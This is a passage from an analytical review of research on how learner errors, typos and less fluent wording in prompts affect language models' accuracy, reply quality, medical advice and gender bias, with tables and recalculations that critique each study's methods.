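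MulTypo deletes a letter, replaces it or swaps it with the next one, each with a probability of 28.25%, and inserts a letter with a probability of 15.25%. Replacements come from neighbouring keys, and swaps involve only letters that a touch typist types with different hands. The program never changes a word's first letter and skips digits and number words. On average, English readers judged 10 out of 15 sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

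Liu and colleagues tested typing slips, which differ from many learners' errors. They used error rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and even the lowest is about three times the share of words that TOEFL candidates misspelled.

### Results on arithmetic

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved. The figures for learner-style rewriting are averages over the eight first languages, calculated from the published results.

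| Model | Clean | Rewritten | Typos (0.1) | Typos (0.7) | Rewritten, with typos (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 77.2 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 | 68.1 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 57.5 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 40.8 |

With rewriting alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 71.7% for the Arabic version to 87.4% for the French one. Its lowest accuracy was 64.6%, for the Arabic version with the most typos.

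Rewriting lowered accuracy by 19 to 22 points in all four models, although the models differ greatly in ability. The heaviest typos lowered it by 6 or 7 points in the large models and about 19 in the small ones. At the lowest typo rate, no model lost more than 3 points.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models and also found modest losses at this rate. On average across several tasks and languages, a rate of 0.1 lowered the smallest Gemma 3 model's score by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%. In English alone, the Gemma models' average score rose by 2%, while Qwen's fell by 5.6% and OLMo's by 3%.

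### Results on open-ended tasks

On IFEval, heavy typos lowered scores more than rewriting did. GPT-5.2 followed all the instructions in 78.4% of clean prompts, 64.3% of rewritten ones and 52.9% of those with the heaviest typos. The table shows each model's losses on the three open-ended tests. IFEval and AlpacaFarm losses are in percentage points, and MT-Bench losses are in points on its five-point scale.

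| Model | IFEval: rewriting | IFEval: typos (0.7) | AlpacaFarm: rewriting | AlpacaFarm: typos (0.7) | MT-Bench: rewriting | MT-Bench: typos (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Liu and colleagues think that typos may have interfered with IFEval's checks, which could explain part of the loss. If a prompt tells the model to use a certain keyword and a typo alters that keyword, a model that copies the altered form fails the check.

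The other two tests depend on an automatic judge, which is not very precise. In a sample of 96 MT-Bench replies, the judge's grade differed from people's by an average of 0.9 points, more than any of the losses in the table. On AlpacaFarm, the judge agreed with people in 72% of comparisons. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether a prompt's fluency also affects the wording of the answer, using 34 open-weight models.

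### Do the two losses add up?

Liu and colleagues compare the loss from both kinds of change together with the sum of the separate losses. Their interaction score is:

δ = (Δ_rewriting + Δ_typos) − Δ_both

Each Δ is the drop from the score on clean prompts. A positive δ means the combined loss is smaller than the sum, and a negative δ means it is larger.

On the Arabic version of GSM8K, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.7% with rewriting, to 91.0% with the heaviest typos, and to 64.6% with both. These are losses of 25.1, 5.8 and 32.2 points. The interaction score is 25.1 + 5.8 − 32.2 = −1.3 points, so the combined loss was slightly larger than the sum of the separate losses.

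Across the GSM8K results, δ averaged 0.1 points. Every value calculated from the published accuracies lies between −3.1 and 4.0 points, so the reported standard deviation of 5.7 points must be a mistake. The losses on HellaSwag and IFEval were also close to additive on average. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B lost 11 points less than the sum of its separate losses, while the other models' losses were close to additive. On AlpacaFarm, the combined loss was about 2 points larger than the sum.

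If the two kinds of error acted independently, their combined effect should be less than the sum of their separate effects, because a problem that a model already fails because of the rewriting cannot be lost again to a typo. A score near zero therefore does not mean that the errors act independently. Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score on the clean version from 96.8% to 91.0%. If they had removed the same share of its correct answers from the Arabic version, its score there would have fallen from 71.7% to 67.4% (71.7 × 91.0 / 96.8). It fell to 64.6%, so typos removed a somewhat larger share of correct answers from the rewritten problems.

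### Did the rewriting spoil the questions?

A drop in accuracy reflects poor understanding only if the altered question still has the same answer. Members of Liu's team compared altered prompts with the originals and passed those that kept both their overall meaning and the information needed for the task. Only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts passed, depending on the first language. Of the prompts with typos, 88% passed at the lowest typo rate, 77% at the middle rate and 63% at the highest.

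A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share q of the questions survives, and that the model is as accurate on these as it was on the clean questions, a. If it gets a share g of the spoiled questions right, its expected accuracy is:

q × a + (1 − q) × g

For GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, a is 96.8%. If q is between 60% and 73% and every spoiled question is unanswerable (g = 0), the expected accuracy is between 58% and 71%. GPT-5.2 scored higher than that with all eight first languages, so spoiled questions could explain the whole loss from rewriting, even if the model still got some of them right. Explaining the whole loss would require 26% of the questions to be unanswerable in the Arabic version, but only 10% in the French version.

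For typos, the same calculation predicts that GPT-5.2 would score about 61% at the highest typo rate, with 63% of the questions intact, but it scored 91%. If the 63% applies to GSM8K, the model must have solved about four-fifths of the problems that the raters considered spoiled. Alternatively, typos may have damaged arithmetic problems less than other prompts, since MulTypo does not alter numbers. The ratings therefore cannot show how many GSM8K problems were unanswerable.

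The ratings also come from a small sample. For each first language and typo rate, the raters saw 45 prompts from all six tests, only ten of them from GSM8K. With 45 prompts, a share of about two-thirds has a margin of error of roughly ±14 points. In a separate check of prompts with both rewriting and typos, 92%, 79% and 71% passed at the three typo rates. These shares are higher than for rewriting alone, although adding typos should not make more prompts pass. The difference may arise because this check used different questions, and only 12 of them.

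### Evidence from other models

Comparing models gives better evidence that the rewriting spoiled problems. If rewriting makes a fixed share of problems unanswerable, every model should lose about the same share of its correct answers. On rewritten GSM8K problems, GPT-5.2 lost 20%, DeepSeek 21%, and Qwen and Llama 25% each. With the heaviest typos, GPT-5.2 lost 6%, DeepSeek 7%, Qwen 22% and Llama 24%. The stronger models therefore coped much better than the weaker ones with typos, but hardly better with rewriting.

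Lee and colleagues found similar results with seven other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. They solved 91% to 96% of the original GSM8K problems but only 65% to 71% of the Arabic-style beginner versions. The newer GPT-5.2 did little better, scoring 71.7% in Liu and colleagues' test, which suggests that the answers to about a quarter of the problems could no longer be recovered.

On another test, WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two words fits a gap, so guessing would be right half the time. The seven models' average accuracy on the beginner versions was between 39% and 47%. Their instructions also allowed them to answer "none of the above", and they may have scored below 50% because they chose it when a sentence no longer made sense.

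One of Lee and colleagues' examples shows how a problem can lose its meaning. "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and later "20% these ones" becomes "20% this one". The model that checks meaning is instructed to ignore grammar and missing prepositions, but a preposition can change the answer to an arithmetic problem, as when a price rises to $5 rather than by $5.

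Human reviewers of a sample of the checker's decisions judged that about 84% of the changes it had accepted kept the meaning intact. Lee and colleagues made an average of 3.1 changes to each Arabic-style beginner problem in GSM8K and 1.2 to each French-style one. If each change independently had a 16% chance of altering the meaning, about 42% of the Arabic-style problems and 19% of the French-style ones would contain a change in meaning. Not all of these would change the answer, so the estimates are reasonably consistent with GPT-5.2 losing 26% of its correct answers on the Arabic-style problems and 10% on the French-style ones.

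The number of changes also helps explain the differences between first languages. The counts in the table come from Lee and colleagues' version of GSM8K, and the accuracies come from Liu and colleagues.

| First language | Changes per problem | GPT-5.2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.2 | 87.4 |
| German | 2.2 | 81.5 |
| Japanese | 3.2 | 80.6 |
| Mandarin | 2.0 | 76.0 |
| Russian | 3.5 | 75.6 |
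| Spanish | 3.5 | 72.6 |
| Portuguese | 3.3 | 72.1 |
| Arabic | 3.1 | 71.7 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better on French-style and Italian-style English partly because they were trained on more text connected with those languages. But the French versions also contain far fewer changes, so the ranking is not good evidence that models work better for French speakers than for Arabic speakers.

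Accuracy also depends on the kind of change. Lee and colleagues also rewrote GSM8K in 18 dialects. The Newfoundland English version had 4.3 changes per problem, more than the Arabic-style version, yet the seven models solved 85% to 91% of the problems. Dialect features such as "there's 66 fish" usually keep all the information, whereas the learner features often delete words.

Liu and colleagues' limit on answer length may also have contributed to the losses, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. In the tests with fixed answers, models could write at most 100 tokens, which is short for a worked solution, and an answer without a readable result counted as wrong. A model that began by restating a faulty question might therefore have run out of tokens before reaching a result. But Lee and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, and their seven models still lost 16 to 21 points on average on the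 beginner versions of GSM8K.

Most of the accuracy lost on GSM8K after rewriting therefore probably comes from problems whose meaning the rewriting changed. Liu and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on only the prompts that kept their original meaning, which would show how much of the loss remains.

### Typos that change a number

Typos can also spoil an arithmetic problem if they fall on a number. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter or digit in 10% of the words, either replacing it with the character on a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next character. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four tests, with reasoning mode off and on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

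| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GSM8K, reasoning on | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average of four tests, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Average of four tests, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-5.4 lost between 4 and 23 points on GSM8K, whereas GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 points at the same typo rate. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which probably explains much of the difference. If swapping digits turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly solves the altered problem is still marked wrong.

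An analysis of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supports this explanation. When swapped characters affected a number, 77% of the originally correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they affected only words. The 33% is still high, so misspelled words also seem to cause these smaller models trouble. Adding fillers such as "um" barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, which fell from 84.5% to 84.0%, while swapped characters lowered it to 56.9%.

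Zhu and colleagues also tested problems that included an irrelevant sentence. Typos in the part needed for the solution lowered the open models' accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in an equally long irrelevant part.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos, but the evidence is fairly weak because each test had only 100 questions. On HellaSwag with reasoning off, accuracy even rose by 3 points when characters were in the wrong order, which gives an idea of how much the results can vary by chance.

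GPT-5.4 is the newest proprietary model in these experiments. No published test of this kind seems to cover models from the second half of 2026, so the figures may overstate how much accuracy current models lose on questions that are still answerable despite the errors.

### Errors in the instruction alone

Errors do less harm when they affect only the instruction and not the material the model has to work on. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) put errors into translation requests but left the text to translate and the language names unchanged. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs, with 500 passages for each pair.

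The study altered four prompts according to seven error profiles. For each profile, it measured the correlation between translation quality and the altered prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the prompt became less similar to the original, but it does not show by how much.

| Profile | What it does to the prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
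| Random | Changes letters at random | 0.77 |
| Phonetic | "Translejt de following lajn" | 0.75 |
| Lazy user | Combines informal wording with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Spelling | "Trranslate ti from" | 0.49 |
| L2 writer | Combines learner-like phrasing with misspellings | 0.44 |
| Informal | "version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Phrasing | "Make this text in" | 0.18 |

Learner-like phrasing had the weakest relationship with quality, and for one prompt the altered versions tended to work better than the original. The profile for L2 writers had a slightly lower correlation than misspellings alone. The researchers simulated learners' errors rather than using real ones. They based the spelling errors on published research and had a language model imitate the phrasing errors, then removed the implausible ones by hand.

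When scores fell, the translations often stayed much the same. Models tended instead to ignore the request to give only a translation, and repeated the source sentence, added comments or, in some cases, answered in the wrong language. The automatic scores penalise added text, but a person could usually find the translation in it. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores, however, more often reflected a worse translation.

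Models sometimes translated correctly even when random errors had made the instruction unreadable. The language names and source text were still clear, which was apparently enough for the models to work out the task. One model treated the garbled instruction as a cipher and tried to decode it.

Most of the realistic errors affected quality less than the choice among the four original prompts did. Schmidtová and colleagues also found that the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. Short prompts were generally less sensitive to errors than longer ones, probably because they had fewer words that an error could affect.

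## Do errors in a prompt change the quality and fairness of the answer?

Most of the tests so far had one right answer, such as a number or a label. But people often ask language models for emails, summaries and stories, and a badly worded request could get a reply that is poor without being false. Zhou and colleagues found that less fluent prompts get somewhat worse replies, although it is unclear how much of this is due to errors. Errors could also make answers less fair. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, found that models relied more on gender stereotypes when sentences contained many errors, but the effect was very small at the lowest error rate they tested.

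### Requests at different levels of skill

Zhou and colleagues collected about 174,000 real prompts that people had sent to chatbots in English or Chinese. They kept only requests for help with writing, such as editing a text, drafting a message or writing fiction. A language model then translated Chinese prompts into English, with a separate level, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), set for each of five skills from a rubric for marking second-language essays. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts.

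One prompt at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". A more fluent version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

The researchers gave the same 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 5. The grader saw a fluent reference translation of the request instead of the version the model had answered. Zhou and colleagues then fitted this regression:

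Q = α + β_C C + β_V V + β_L L + β_M M + β_S log₁₀(S) + other terms

Q is the grade. C, V, L and M are the prompt's scores for content, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting). S is the size of the model, and the other terms account for the model's family and the lengths of the prompt and the reply.

Each additional point on one of the four skills was associated with an increase in quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of about 0.21 points.

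Being weak in one skill therefore lowers the score less than using a smaller model would. But weak writers are often weak in several skills at once. The four coefficients range from 0.04 to 0.14, so a one-point improvement in all four skills would add between 0.26 and 0.46 points on a five-point scale, which is more than the gain from the larger model.

These figures may leave out part of the effect. If poor prompts lead to shorter and less useful replies, a regression that controls for reply length will not count that loss.

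### Is it the spelling, the grammar or the content?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the way a prompt develops its ideas, but their results only partly fit this. The table shows the direction of each skill's relationship with the quality of the reply and with the reply's scores on the same writing rubric. Each matched pair consists of two Chinese prompts with similar meanings, which the researchers translated at different skill levels.

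| Skill in the prompt | Quality, 34 models | Quality, matched pairs | Writing skill in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Positive, larger | Positive | Positive |
| Organization | Left out | Near zero | Positive |
| Vocabulary | Positive, smaller | Positive | Positive |
| Language use | Positive, smaller | Negative | Negative |
| Mechanics | Positive, larger | Positive | Negative |

Mechanics is the most superficial of the five skills, yet it had one of the two larger coefficients for quality. Grammar, which also concerns surface mistakes, had a small or negative coefficient. The results therefore do not clearly separate surface mistakes from higher-level qualities. Zhou and colleagues' explanation of the coefficients is more convincing than their conclusion. They suggest that content and mechanics affect how clearly a prompt communicates the request, while better grammar adds little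 once the request is understandable.

Even the coefficient for mechanics does not isolate spelling, because mechanics also includes formatting and paragraph breaks, which may help a model distinguish an instruction from the text it has to edit. The researchers used a checking program to count the spelling and grammar errors in the prompts but did not report how those counts related to the quality of the replies.

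Low content is a lack of detail rather than a language error. The instructions for level 1 asked for vague ideas, and those for level 4 asked for specific, relevant details. A vague request gives a model less information, even if the English is perfect. The grader compared each reply with the full reference request, so it could have penalized a reply for missing something that the prompt never mentioned. However, people who rated 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, and prompts with a lower content level did not score worse.

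The negative results for grammar are probably not a sign that bad grammar helps. The five skills tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. A standard measure of this overlap is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one skill that the other variables explain. For organization the factor was above 5, so the other variables explained over 80% of its variation. Zhou and colleagues therefore left organization out of the main regression, but they kept it in the two analyses where grammar had a negative coefficient. When two skills always rise together by equal amounts, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.1 predict the same grades as coefficients of 0.3 and −0.1, so a regression can estimate their combined effect but not the effect of each.

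Another weakness of the matched pairs is that the two prompts in each pair are different requests with similar meanings. FABLE contains several versions of the same request, and comparing the replies to those would have been a cleaner test.

The results also varied with the task. Grammar and mechanics were only weakly related to reply quality in translation requests. Content and vocabulary mattered less in editing and personal writing than in other tasks. In fiction, prompts with richer vocabulary got slightly worse replies.

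### How far to trust the scores

The automatic grader's agreement with people was only moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between its grades and the average of two human graders on 100 replies. If its mistakes are random, they make the coefficients less precise but do not bias them.

Random errors in scoring the prompts tend to shrink the regression coefficient for writing skill. When Zhou and colleagues tested their scoring model on 656 learner texts, its average score correlated at only 0.47 with the writers' proficiency levels. The true relationship between skill and quality may therefore be stronger than the regression estimate. But the scores may also contain systematic errors, such as rating a prompt as poor because it is short, which could bias the results in either direction.

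The grader, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 34 models tested. It may have favoured its own replies, but that would mostly distort comparisons between models, not between prompts.

How well the prompts represent L2 writers is less clear. A model wrote all of them by translating Chinese originals, following a description of a weak writer. A person with limited English might simplify the request or avoid a difficult phrase, but the model had to translate everything. The study also counted only the first reply, although a user who gets a poor one can ask again. Zhou and colleagues reasonably point out that asking again takes extra time and effort, which is itself a disadvantage.

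### Do replies copy the prompt?

Zhou and colleagues found little sign that the model copies mistakes from a prompt into its reply. The prompt's skill scores were only weakly related to the number of spelling and grammar errors in the reply. The largest differences were in how easy the replies were to read.

Models did mirror other features of the prompt. Prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got replies that scored lower on the writing rubric. This part of the study used only three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), and its regression did not account for length.

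Zhou and colleagues treat this mirroring as a penalty for less fluent users. It would penalize a job applicant, who may need a letter in better English than they can write. For other purposes, a reply in simple words may be what the user needs.

There is independent evidence that models adapt to the style of a conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took dialogues between two people and had 16 models write one person's turns. One of the three collections, DailyDialog, consists of conversations by English learners. For features such as length and the use of articles or pronouns, they measured similarity to the previous turn with this score:

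LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the values of the feature in the two turns. If articles make up 4% of the words in one turn and 6% in the next, the score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

In 81% of the comparisons, the models' turns were significantly closer in length to the previous turn than randomly chosen turns were, and in 62.5% they were significantly closer than the original human replies. Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, generally adapted less than models without it. Chatbots have had this training, so they probably mirror their users less than the full set of results suggests. The study did not measure whether the models copied errors.

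A similar pattern appears in real use. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompts and replies in about a million conversations. The average was 12.2 years for both. For software development it was 13.8 for both, and for everyday personal tasks it was 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for replies. This does not show that the wording of a prompt determines the level of the reply, because a technical question usually needs a technical answer.

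### Typos in messages from patients

Changes in medical advice may do harm, unlike most changes in style. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect the advice, including typos, extra spaces and capital letters. The typos and spaces were partly meant to imitate patients with limited English. They tested four models, all now old: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model.

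A model's advice can vary even when the message stays the same, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much more it varied when they altered the message. Typos changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home in an extra 7.0% of cases, and the advice on whether to see a clinician in an extra 3.1%.

These changes went in both directions. Typos did not significantly change how often models switched to recommending care at home. They did make models wrongly recommend it to patients who needed more care slightly more often, a significant increase of 1.8 percentage points. For most of the nine alterations, models were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against seeing a clinician.

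In simulated conversations between a patient and a model, typos lowered the accuracy of diagnoses by 6.5 to 7.5 points. Swapping the patient's gender or writing everything in capitals lowered it by about as much. The test or the models seem to have been sensitive to almost any change, so the result is weak evidence of an effect specific to misspellings.

### Knowing about the writer

L2 writers may get worse answers even if their prompts contain no errors. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that all the models it tested did worse for users with less education, lower English proficiency or both. In the experiment by Reusens and colleagues, the label "non-native" lowered one model's accuracy regardless of who wrote the prompt. To find out whether errors themselves make answers less fair, researchers have to vary the errors while keeping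 everything about the people involved the same.

### Errors and gender stereotypes

Marcuzzi and colleagues used a program to insert errors into three existing tests of social bias. The errors were in determiners (such as articles), prepositions, verbs and spelling, at rates of about 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens. The program left names of groups, occupations, questions and answer options unchanged. The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

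The clearest results come from WinoBias, in which a model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the pronoun refers to the housekeeper, which goes against the stereotype that housekeepers are women. With "her" in place of "him", the answer is the same but fits the stereotype. The bias score is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence:

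B = Acc_pro − Acc_anti

Acc_pro is the percentage of correct answers on sentences that fit the stereotype, and Acc_anti is the percentage on sentences that go against it. On clean text, Llama 3.1 8B had an Acc_pro of 89.0% and an Acc_anti of 59.8%, so its bias score, the difference between them, was 29.2. A model unaffected by stereotypes would score 0. The table gives the bias scores at each error rate.

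| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

Bias scores rose by 2.9 to 6.2 points at the highest error rate, but by only 0.3 points on average at 5%. The choice of model affected the scores much more than the errors did, since Qwen2.5 32B scored lower with 30% errors than Llama did on clean text.

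Marcuzzi and colleagues chose their error rates to match learner corpora, which they say usually have errors in 10 to 20% of tokens. But those corpora include every type of error, and the four types in this experiment make up only 37% to 43% of the corrections. In FCE, where the overall rate is about 11.5%, these four types would affect roughly 5% of tokens. The 5% column is therefore the closest match to FCE for these types, although other errors, such as wrong word choice, might add to the bias.

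### Why prepositions had the largest effect

The program also inserted each type of error separately. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, across the five models at an error rate of 30%.

| Error type | Accuracy lost, fits stereotype | Accuracy lost, against stereotype | Rise in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Spelling | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Verb | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
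| Preposition | 4.1 | 12.4 | 8.2 |
| All four together | 4.8 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

Preposition errors raised the bias more than a mixture of all four types of error at the same rate. Marcuzzi and colleagues think this is because prepositions show how the parts of a sentence are related, and a model needs that information to identify the right person when the stereotype suggests the wrong one.

However, no learner writes like this. Even the beginners in W&I+LOCNESS make only about 1.4 preposition errors per 100 tokens. Some of the inserted errors are also implausible, such as "within his meticulous concern" for "for his meticulous concern". With 5% preposition errors, still more than three times the beginners' rate, no model's bias score rose by more than 0.9 points.

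Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that errors make sentences harder to understand, and that models then fall back on stereotypes. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.76 between the rise in bias and the loss of accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype, which they use to measure lost comprehension. The calculation combines four error rates, and both quantities increase with the error rate, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. But at the 30% rate, the four types of error rank in the same order on both measures, which a difference in rates cannot explain.

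The accuracy figures give better support to the argument. Suppose that errors stop a model from understanding some share u of the sentences, chosen at random, and that it then picks the stereotypical answer with probability p. Let a and b be its original accuracies on sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. The losses would be:

- fits the stereotype: u × (a − p)
- goes against the stereotype: u × (b − (1 − p))

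On clean text, the five models averaged 93.3% accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and 76.6% on sentences that went against it. With all four error types together, they lost 4.8 and 9.8 points. Solving the two equations gives u = 0.21 and p = 0.70. In this simple account, the models lost track of about a fifth of the sentences and chose the stereotypical answer for 70% of those. If they had guessed evenly (p = 0.5), they would have lost more accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype than on the others, and the bias score would have fallen.

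Marcuzzi and colleagues also checked that the extra loss was specific to stereotypes. With 30% errors, the models lost 2.9 to 4.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 8.7 to 11.3 points on WinoBias sentences that go against the stereotype.

The stereotype sometimes appeared explicitly in the models' written reasoning. When the program turned the carpenter sentence into "Trhe carpenter stopped the housekeeper and at help him", Mistral chose the carpenter in 8 out of 10 attempts, and in one its reasoning included the claim that housekeepers are typically female. With "her" instead of "him" and the same errors, it chose the housekeeper every time. The researchers selected such examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples do not show how common this reasoning was.

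The study did not test people on the altered sentences. Some errors may have made it unclear who the pronoun referred to, and people might then have relied on stereotypes too.

Errors in the instruction alone barely changed the WinoBias scores. The instruction is the same for every sentence and does not describe the people in each sentence, so errors there do not hide the information needed to resolve the pronoun.

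### Less regular results in the other tests

In BBQ, a model answers a question about people when the text doesn't give enough information. For example, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The score is:

B = (n_pro − n_anti) / (n_pro + n_anti)

Here n_pro is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, and n_anti is the number that contradict it. Marcuzzi and colleagues multiply the result by 100. They removed the "unknown" option, so the score measures which way a model leans when it has to choose, not how often it would apply a stereotype if it could decline to answer.

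On gender, all five models scored higher at 30% errors than on clean text, but the increase was not steady. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 7.1 on clean text to 1.4 at 5% errors, then rose to 11.1 at 30%. Mistral rose from 23.5 on clean text to 30.8 at 20%, then fell to 25.7 at 30%.

In the third test, DiscrimEvalGen, a model must give an opportunity to one of two people, such as a man or a woman. On clean text, all five models favoured the woman. At the highest error rate, this preference was stronger in four models but weaker in Qwen2.5 32B. Greater bias here therefore means favouring the woman more, rather than relying on a stereotype against women.

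The results for race and religion were weaker still, and some showed less bias when the text had errors. On BBQ's questions about race, for example, Qwen2.5 14B's bias score fell from 10.5 on clean text to 2.9 at the 10% error rate. The general claim that grammatical errors increase social bias therefore depends mainly on the WinoBias results for gender stereotypes.

### Training on sentences with errors

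If models fall back on stereotypes because they cannot follow a faulty sentence, training on faulty sentences should help. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on WinoGrande, the fill-the-gap test. They first removed every item containing an explicitly gendered word or an occupation that appears in WinoBias, so that the training could not correct the stereotypes directly.

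Two versions of the model were trained on the same 8,978 answers, which the original model had produced. One version was trained with clean questions and the other with questions containing errors, so any difference between the two comes from the errors. The table gives the bias scores for gender.

| Version | WinoBias, clean | WinoBias, 30% errors | BBQ, clean | BBQ, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
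| Original | 29.2 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| Trained on clean questions | 27.4 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Trained on questions with errors | 28.6 | 31.6 | 23.0 | 19.0 |

Errors raised the WinoBias score by 5.2 points in the original model and by 3.0 points after training with errors. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, but at 30% errors the trained model's score was significantly lower than the original model's.

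On BBQ, the bias score of the version trained with errors fell when the questions contained errors. But on clean questions this version scored 23.0, compared with 16.0 for the version trained without errors. Training on errors may therefore have made the model more biased on correct English in this test, which would be worse for users who make few mistakes.

The training did not make the model better at handling errors in MMLU. The same program generated the training and test errors, and the researchers fine-tuned only one model, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help with learners' real errors.

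## Which repairs work, and when should errors be kept?

Marcuzzi and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of errors by training a model on text that contains them. A developer can also correct the text before the model reads it. Both methods can recover some of the lost accuracy. But a corrector may change what the writer meant, and training helps mostly with errors like those in the training text. For some tasks, such as grading a learner's English, either method can remove information the system needs.

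### Correcting the text first

Spelling alone often leaves a corrector with many possible words. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, counted 26 dictionary entries that differ from "like" by one character, including "bike", "live" and "lime". Classic correctors choose the candidate c with the highest value of:

P(c | context) × P(w | c)

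Here w is the word as written. The first factor is how likely c is in that place, and the second is how often people who mean c write w.

In the exam answer, the student wrote "impared" for "improved". Suppose people write "impared" once in every 100 times they mean "impaired", but only once in every 100,000 times they mean "improved". The corrector will then choose "improved" only if the context makes it more than 1,000 times as likely as "impaired". The rest of the sentence does not, so a corrector that cannot see the exam question would choose "impaired", the opposite of what the student meant.

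A large language model can take the question and the whole answer into account, but it tends to change too much. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested models on learner sentences that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. With a plain request for corrections, precision was often below 45%, so more than half of a model's changes did not match the annotators' changes. Telling the models to make minimal edits improved every model's overall score except that of Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly changed. It also lowered recall, the share of the annotators' corrections that a model made, by 6 to 22 points.

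Unnecessary changes matter because most of a learner's words are correct. TOEFL candidates misspelled about 34 words in every 1,000. A corrector that fixed 80% of those and wrongly changed 1% of the other words would fix about 27 errors and introduce about 10 new ones.

### How much accuracy does correction recover?

A simple measure is the share of the lost accuracy that a repair restores:

R = (A_repaired − A_original) / (A_clean − A_original)

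A_original is the score on text with errors, A_repaired the score after the repair, and A_clean the score on text without errors.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) reports an early test using Google Translate and Google's spell-checker. Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and learner corpora, then replaced every word in a set of talks for which they had an error. This altered 40% to 51% of the words, far more than learners get wrong. They then accepted the spell-checker's first suggestion for each mistake. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English, and R, calculated from those scores.

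| Language | Clean | With errors | After spell-checking | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 18% |
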